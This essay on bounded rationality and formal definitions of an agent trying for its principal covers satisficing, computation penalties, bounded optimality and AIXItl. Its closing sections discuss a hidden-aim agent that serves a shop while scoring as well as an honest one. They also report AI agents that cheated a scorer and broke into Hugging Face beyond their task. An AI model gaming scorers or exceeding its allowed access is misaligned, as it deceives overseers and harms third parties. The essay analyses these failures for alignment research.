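An agent that doesn't insist on the best act can search much less. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, simulated choices among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. An agent that examines such policies in random order and accepts the first with a utility of at least 0.81, its aspiration level, looks at about ten on average, because a tenth of them are that good. With an aspiration level of 0.98, it looks at about 100. These averages would be the same for a billion policies, since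 only the share of good ones matters. The agent can also recognize a good enough policy, and stop, without comparing it to any other.

But satisficing isn't always fast, or even possible. Ortega and colleagues assume that evaluating one policy takes a fixed number of steps, but calculating the expected reward of a single small policy in a POMDP can be PP-hard. If the aspiration level A is too high, the search may never end. Deciding whether any policy reaches A is the threshold problem from the planning theorems, which is PSPACE-hard with a fixed deadline and undecidable without one.

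A low aspiration level avoids these problems but is too weak a standard. Suppose the fruit agent has an aspiration level of 60 and has found an order worth 60 when the principal hands it a note describing an order worth 80. A satisficer may ignore the note even though reading it would take almost no effort, and by ordinary standards an agent that does this isn't trying very hard.

### The best act in some worlds, or most of the time

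A designer can keep exact maximization and restrict the environments the agent must handle. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* recounts that Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested in 1987 limiting the environment's complexity until an agent could compute the rational choice in time, and that Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against the idea in 1991. Suitable restrictions include letting the agent see the state or keeping its belief network close to a tree. But a principal's world may not satisfy them, particularly if it contains other agents as complicated as the one being designed.

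Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a class of worlds that the agent can't fully describe. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an option and sees an outcome. Each of its hypotheses fixes only some features of the outcome, and an adversary controls the rest. A fruit buyer might learn how quality depends on its order, for instance, while someone else decides how late the van arrives. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. The learner's regret is

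$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Kosoy and Pathak give a learning method that runs in polynomial time and has regret that grows roughly as √T. If the regret were exactly 10√T, the average regret per round would be 0.1 over 10,000 rounds and 0.01 over a million. The method requires rewards to be linear and each hypothesis to consist of linear equations linking the chosen option to the average outcome. Several small generalizations of this class are NP-hard. Besides restricting the class of worlds, the guarantee allows the agent to make mistakes while it learns, and it uses a worst-case benchmark instead of expected utility under a single prior.

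Other guarantees allow occasional failures. For agents that learn an unknown MDP, Leike describes a standard guarantee of this kind: with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent is more than ε worse than optimal on at most C steps. In the best bound Leike reports, if the MDP has N possible transitions and the discount factor is γ, then C is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

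For a robot with 20 states, five actions and two possible results of each action, N is 200. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 60 million steps, so a robot could meet this standard and still serve its principal badly for years. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies the number of steps by 1,000.

Some mistakes are also permanent. An agent using Thompson sampling repeatedly picks a possible world at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that world were real. Leike proves that this agent approaches optimal behavior in any environment within a broad class, where "optimal" means the best that is still possible. A robot that has shredded the only copy of a contract still counts as optimal if it then does as well as anyone could without the contract. To show that the agent's average loss also shrinks to zero, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its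 mistakes.

A learner can meet a long-run guarantee even when the calculation it needs is intractable. Kosoy and Pathak point out that it can postpone an exponentially long calculation until so many rounds have passed that the calculation is short by comparison. If the calculation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the learner can act arbitrarily for the first 2¹⁰⁰ rounds and still count as running in polynomial time, with an average regret that eventually vanishes. They rule this out by requiring regret to be at most p·T^(1−α), where p is a polynomial in the problem's size, T is the number of rounds, and α > 0 is fixed.

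### Charging for computation

A definition can count the computation an agent uses to find good choices, instead of excusing bad ones. This matters in practice, since *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes two traditions in game theory, one that reduces an agent's utility for the computation it uses and one that limits how much the agent can compute.

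Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, work out the charging approach for a single agent. The agent chooses a program M, and the program chooses the act. The expected utility of M is

$$\sum_{s,t}\Pr(s,t)\;u\big(s,\,t,\,M(s,t),\,C(M,s,t)\big)$$

where s is the state of the world, t is the program's input, M(s,t) is the act, and C(M,s,t) is the program's complexity, such as its running time. The agent may be uncertain about a program's output or running time, so the states can include ones that are logically impossible, for example one in which 91 is prime.

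In one of their examples, an agent has to say whether a number is prime. It gains $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. Many people would pass on all but simple numbers, but the best program depends on where the numbers come from. About 96 percent of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are not prime, so if they are picked at random, a program that always answers "not prime" earns about $925 on average without doing any arithmetic.

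Penalizing computation also gives hints a value that ordinary decision theory misses. Suppose a secret number is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. By the usual measure, learning the first 20 digits is worthless because they reveal nothing about the secret. Halpern and Pass assign a utility of 10 to opening the safe and subtract 10 for running more than 2²⁰ steps. If each attempt takes one step, an agent without the hint can make about a million attempts without penalty, which gives it about a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe. With the hint, it can try every remaining combination without penalty, so the hint is worth almost 10.

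The agent's programs still maximize expected utility, but its acts may look incoherent to someone who considers only the outcomes. For example, when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, newcomers chose them much more often than professors already enrolled in a plan did. Halpern and Pass show that not switching can be rational if comparing plans takes a lot of effort and the existing members are fairly satisfied.

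A penalty for computation can also lead an agent to stop listening to its principal. Suppose the principal is equally likely to want apples or oranges, each message about this is correct 80 percent of the time, and buying the right fruit is worth 1. If the penalty for reading a message is 0.05, the agent should read until one fruit is two messages ahead. It then buys the right fruit 94 percent of the time, reads about 2.9 messages on average, and ignores the rest. If the delay from reading each message is a loss of 0.05 to the principal, the agent is right to stop. If the agent merely chose the penalty to spare itself effort, it is shirking, even though it still maximizes the formula. A definition of trying therefore has to base the penalty on the principal's loss from computation rather than let the agent set it.

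Ortega and colleagues charge for information instead of running time. Let Q(x) be the probability with which the agent would choose option x without any deliberation. It then picks new probabilities P to maximize

$$\sum_x P(x)\,U(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The second sum measures how far deliberation moves the agent from Q, and α sets the penalty for moving. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x)e^(αU(x)). If apples are worth 1, oranges are worth 1/4 and Q is even, an agent with α = 4 chooses apples about 95 percent of the time. This approach tolerates errors smoothly, but its penalty doesn't measure computation in general. The penalty for moving from an even choice to certainty about one fruit is never more than (ln 2)/α, even if working out which fruit is better requires counting the satisfying assignments of a huge formula.

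Choosing the best program takes computation too. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges that calculating the probabilities may itself take a lot of computation, and that it is unclear what counts as optimal for an agent that doesn't have them. If the computation used to choose its program also counts against the agent, it needs a second program to make that choice, a third to choose the second, and so on.

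### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by having the designer choose one program for all the agent's decisions and install it before the agent starts. The agent then doesn't have to find the best deliberation for each decision, a problem that is often harder than the decision itself.

For a machine M, let 𝓛_M be the set of programs that M can run, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that results from running program l on M across a set of environments E. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program satisfies

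$$l_{\text{opt}}\in\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Bounded optimality compares only the policies M can carry out, whereas exact maximization also compares policies that no program could carry out in time. V includes the effects of delay because the world keeps changing while the program runs. For example, a chess program that finds perfect moves but runs out of time scores a loss.

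Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of utility for each second it thinks. An exact search that takes 8 seconds to find an option worth 10 yields 10 − 8 = 2, while a simple rule that takes 1 second to find one worth 7 yields 7 − 1 = 6. If these are the only programs available, the agent that uses the rule is bounded-optimal, although it never picks the best option. Russell and Subramanian prove that when utility falls at a constant rate with time, and a program is a sequence of such procedures, it is optimal to run only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the utility lost while it runs. Which program is bounded-optimal depends on the machine. On a computer four times as fast, it is the search, which yields 8 while the rule yields 6.75.

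An uncertain deadline can make running both the rule and the search better than running either alone. If delay doesn't make an answer less valuable, but a deadline arrives at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, the rule alone is worth 6.3 on average and the search alone is worth 2. Running the rule and then the search is worth 6.6, because the agent has the rule's answer ready if the deadline interrupts the search. Russell and Subramanian found a similar benefit when they simulated a mail-sorting machine that reads zip codes with neural networks. At the best rate, about six letters a minute, an optimized sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

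A machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists. This is an advantage over exact maximization, which has no solution for the robot that always does better by waiting one more step for mail. A deterministic program with 10 bits of memory and no sensor readings can wait at most about 1,000 steps before it leaves or repeats itself forever.

Finding the best program can be hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(67,108,864) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Even choosing the best sequence of ready-made procedures can be hard. Russell and Subramanian cite a proof by John Binder that any algorithm for this problem may need exponentially many lookups if it can only look up the probability that the deadline has arrived by a given time. They have no general hardness proof for this scheduling problem, but,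 as shown earlier, finding the best small policy for a POMDP is NP^PP-complete.

The designer can settle for a program that is close to the best. Suppose training produces procedures whose quality is within ε of the best for their running times, and estimates that quality to within ε′. Then the sequence of procedures with the highest estimated quality is within ε + 2ε′ of the bounded optimum. If ε is 0.02 and ε′ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee holds with high probability, and only for kinds of procedure that can be learned this well from examples.

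Russell and Subramanian also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of complexity n. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal in the worst case if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n > n₀,

$$V^*(l,\,kM,\,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',\,M,\,n)$$

where kM is a machine k times as fast as M, or with k times the memory. A program meets this standard if a faster computer is all it needs to match every competitor on the original machine.

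With this much slack, one program can handle any deadline. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8, and so on. In our example, it runs the rule three times and then the search, which takes 11 seconds in total. On a machine four times as fast, it has the rule's answer after 0.25 seconds and the search's after 2.75. On the original machine, no program can have the rule's answer before 1 second or the search's before 8. If delay lowers utility and there is no deadline, the program also needs an aspiration level to determine when it stops.

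The constant k must not depend on the problem's complexity, but it can be any size. Russell and Subramanian would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous", so the designer has to decide how much wasted computation is acceptable.

### AIXItl and provable estimates

Hutter made a computable version of AIXI by limiting the programs it considers. AIXItl uses only programs of at most l bits that compute for at most time t per step. It relies on what *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes as a "best vote":

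1. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward it will obtain from then on.
2. Before acting, AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a length l_P. It keeps a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its own value.
3. At each step, it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, AIXItl's initial proof search takes time proportional to l_P² × 2^(l_P), and each later step takes time proportional to 2^l × t. If l is 50 bits (about six characters of text) and t is one second, a single step takes about 36 million years, so the procedure is finite but too slow for anyone to use.

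AIXItl is not bounded-optimal either. Hutter writes that the ideal agent would compute for time t per step and be at least as intelligent as any other program that does so. AIXItl outperforms programs limited to time t only by using about 2^l times as much time, which is the kind of enormous constant that Russell and Subramanian had in mind.

The need for proofs also limits AIXItl, because it has to ignore good programs whose quality has no short proof. Suppose one program has a true value of 0.9, but the highest estimate that can be proved for it is 0.3. Another has a true value of 0.5 and a provable estimate of 0.45. AIXItl follows the second program, even though the first is better. Without the proofs, it would follow any program that output a high estimate of its own value. AIXItl may also follow different programs at different steps, so its choices need not form a single coherent plan.

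### Performance at every budget

Bounded optimality fixes one machine, but an agent's available computation often varies. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) instead evaluates a system at every work budget. A system's "grasp" of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach with at most w units of work and some input of at most λ symbols, where w is the work budget and λ is the information allowance. One system dominates another if, with the same allowance, it can reach every level the other can, using no more work than the other does.

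Counting information separately matters because a hint can replace work, as half the combination did with the safe. Without a limit on λ, someone could give the system the whole answer and then credit the system with finding it.

An evaluator can in principle compute a system's grasp at a given budget by running the system on every allowed input until it finishes or uses up the budget. This is impractical if long inputs are allowed, since there are about 10³⁰ inputs of 100 bits. The definition also gives up the idea of a single best agent, because one system may do better with a small budget and another with a large one.

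For an agent with limited computation, storing a useful result can be better than acting at once. Sunehag therefore treats producing a good routine as a task that itself takes computation. He describes a search that tests every routine up to a chosen length on a set of training tasks, with exhaustive search running alongside each one as a backup. Exhaustive search alone is also a candidate, so the best candidate never takes more total work than it does on the training tasks, though it may not reduce the work on new ones.

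### Equal scores, different aims

None of these definitions reliably separates an agent that aims at its principal's good from one that has a different aim but scores the same. Both fruit agents find an order worth 70 in one second, although one searches for the principal's good and the other for a shop's revenue.

| Definition | An agent that serves the shop also meets it if |
|---|---|
| Satisficing | its orders reach the aspiration level |
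| Exact maximization in a restricted class of worlds | the shop's best order is also the principal's in all those worlds |
| A high-probability guarantee | the two interests rarely conflict |
| Charging for computation | its orders, less their cost, are worth as much as any program's |
| Bounded optimality | no program on its machine serves the principal better on average |

The table omits AIXItl because it is a particular agent, but it has the same flaw. AIXItl follows the program that serves the shop if that program has the highest provable estimate of the principal's reward.

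This is because each definition uses the principal's utility to evaluate the agent from outside. Russell and Subramanian state explicitly that the utility function defines the designer's problem and that the agent's program doesn't have to represent it. That is reasonable for a theory of good design, but "trying", in Christiano's sense, is about an agent's motives.

Testing more situations helps to some extent, as the hour-long search and the note did with the fruit agents. A grasp profile would show that the first agent can reach 90 with an hour of work, but it would partly hide the second agent's flaw. If an allowed input can make that agent stop after one second, its profile still shows 70 at the one-hour budget, even though the agent delivers 55 when left to run. Sunehag adds a measure of how reliably a system succeeds when its input is fixed and its random choices vary, which gives less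 credit for results that only a special input would produce.

Ranking agents by score can also put the wrong one first. An honest but clumsy agent might always find orders worth 70. A skillful agent that serves the shop might find orders worth 90 in the 99 percent of cases where the shop and the principal want the same thing, and orders worth 0 in the rest, for an average of 89.1. Any cutoff low enough to admit the honest agent also admits the skillful one. Requiring the highest possible score might exclude the skillful agent, but it would also exclude the honest one.

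Investigators faced a similar uncertainty after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during security evaluations in July 2026. According to Sunehag's account of their reports, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat the scorer had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, so they could pass only by cheating. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but this rarely restrained them. The reports don't establish how much of the failure came from limited reasoning and how much from competing objectives.
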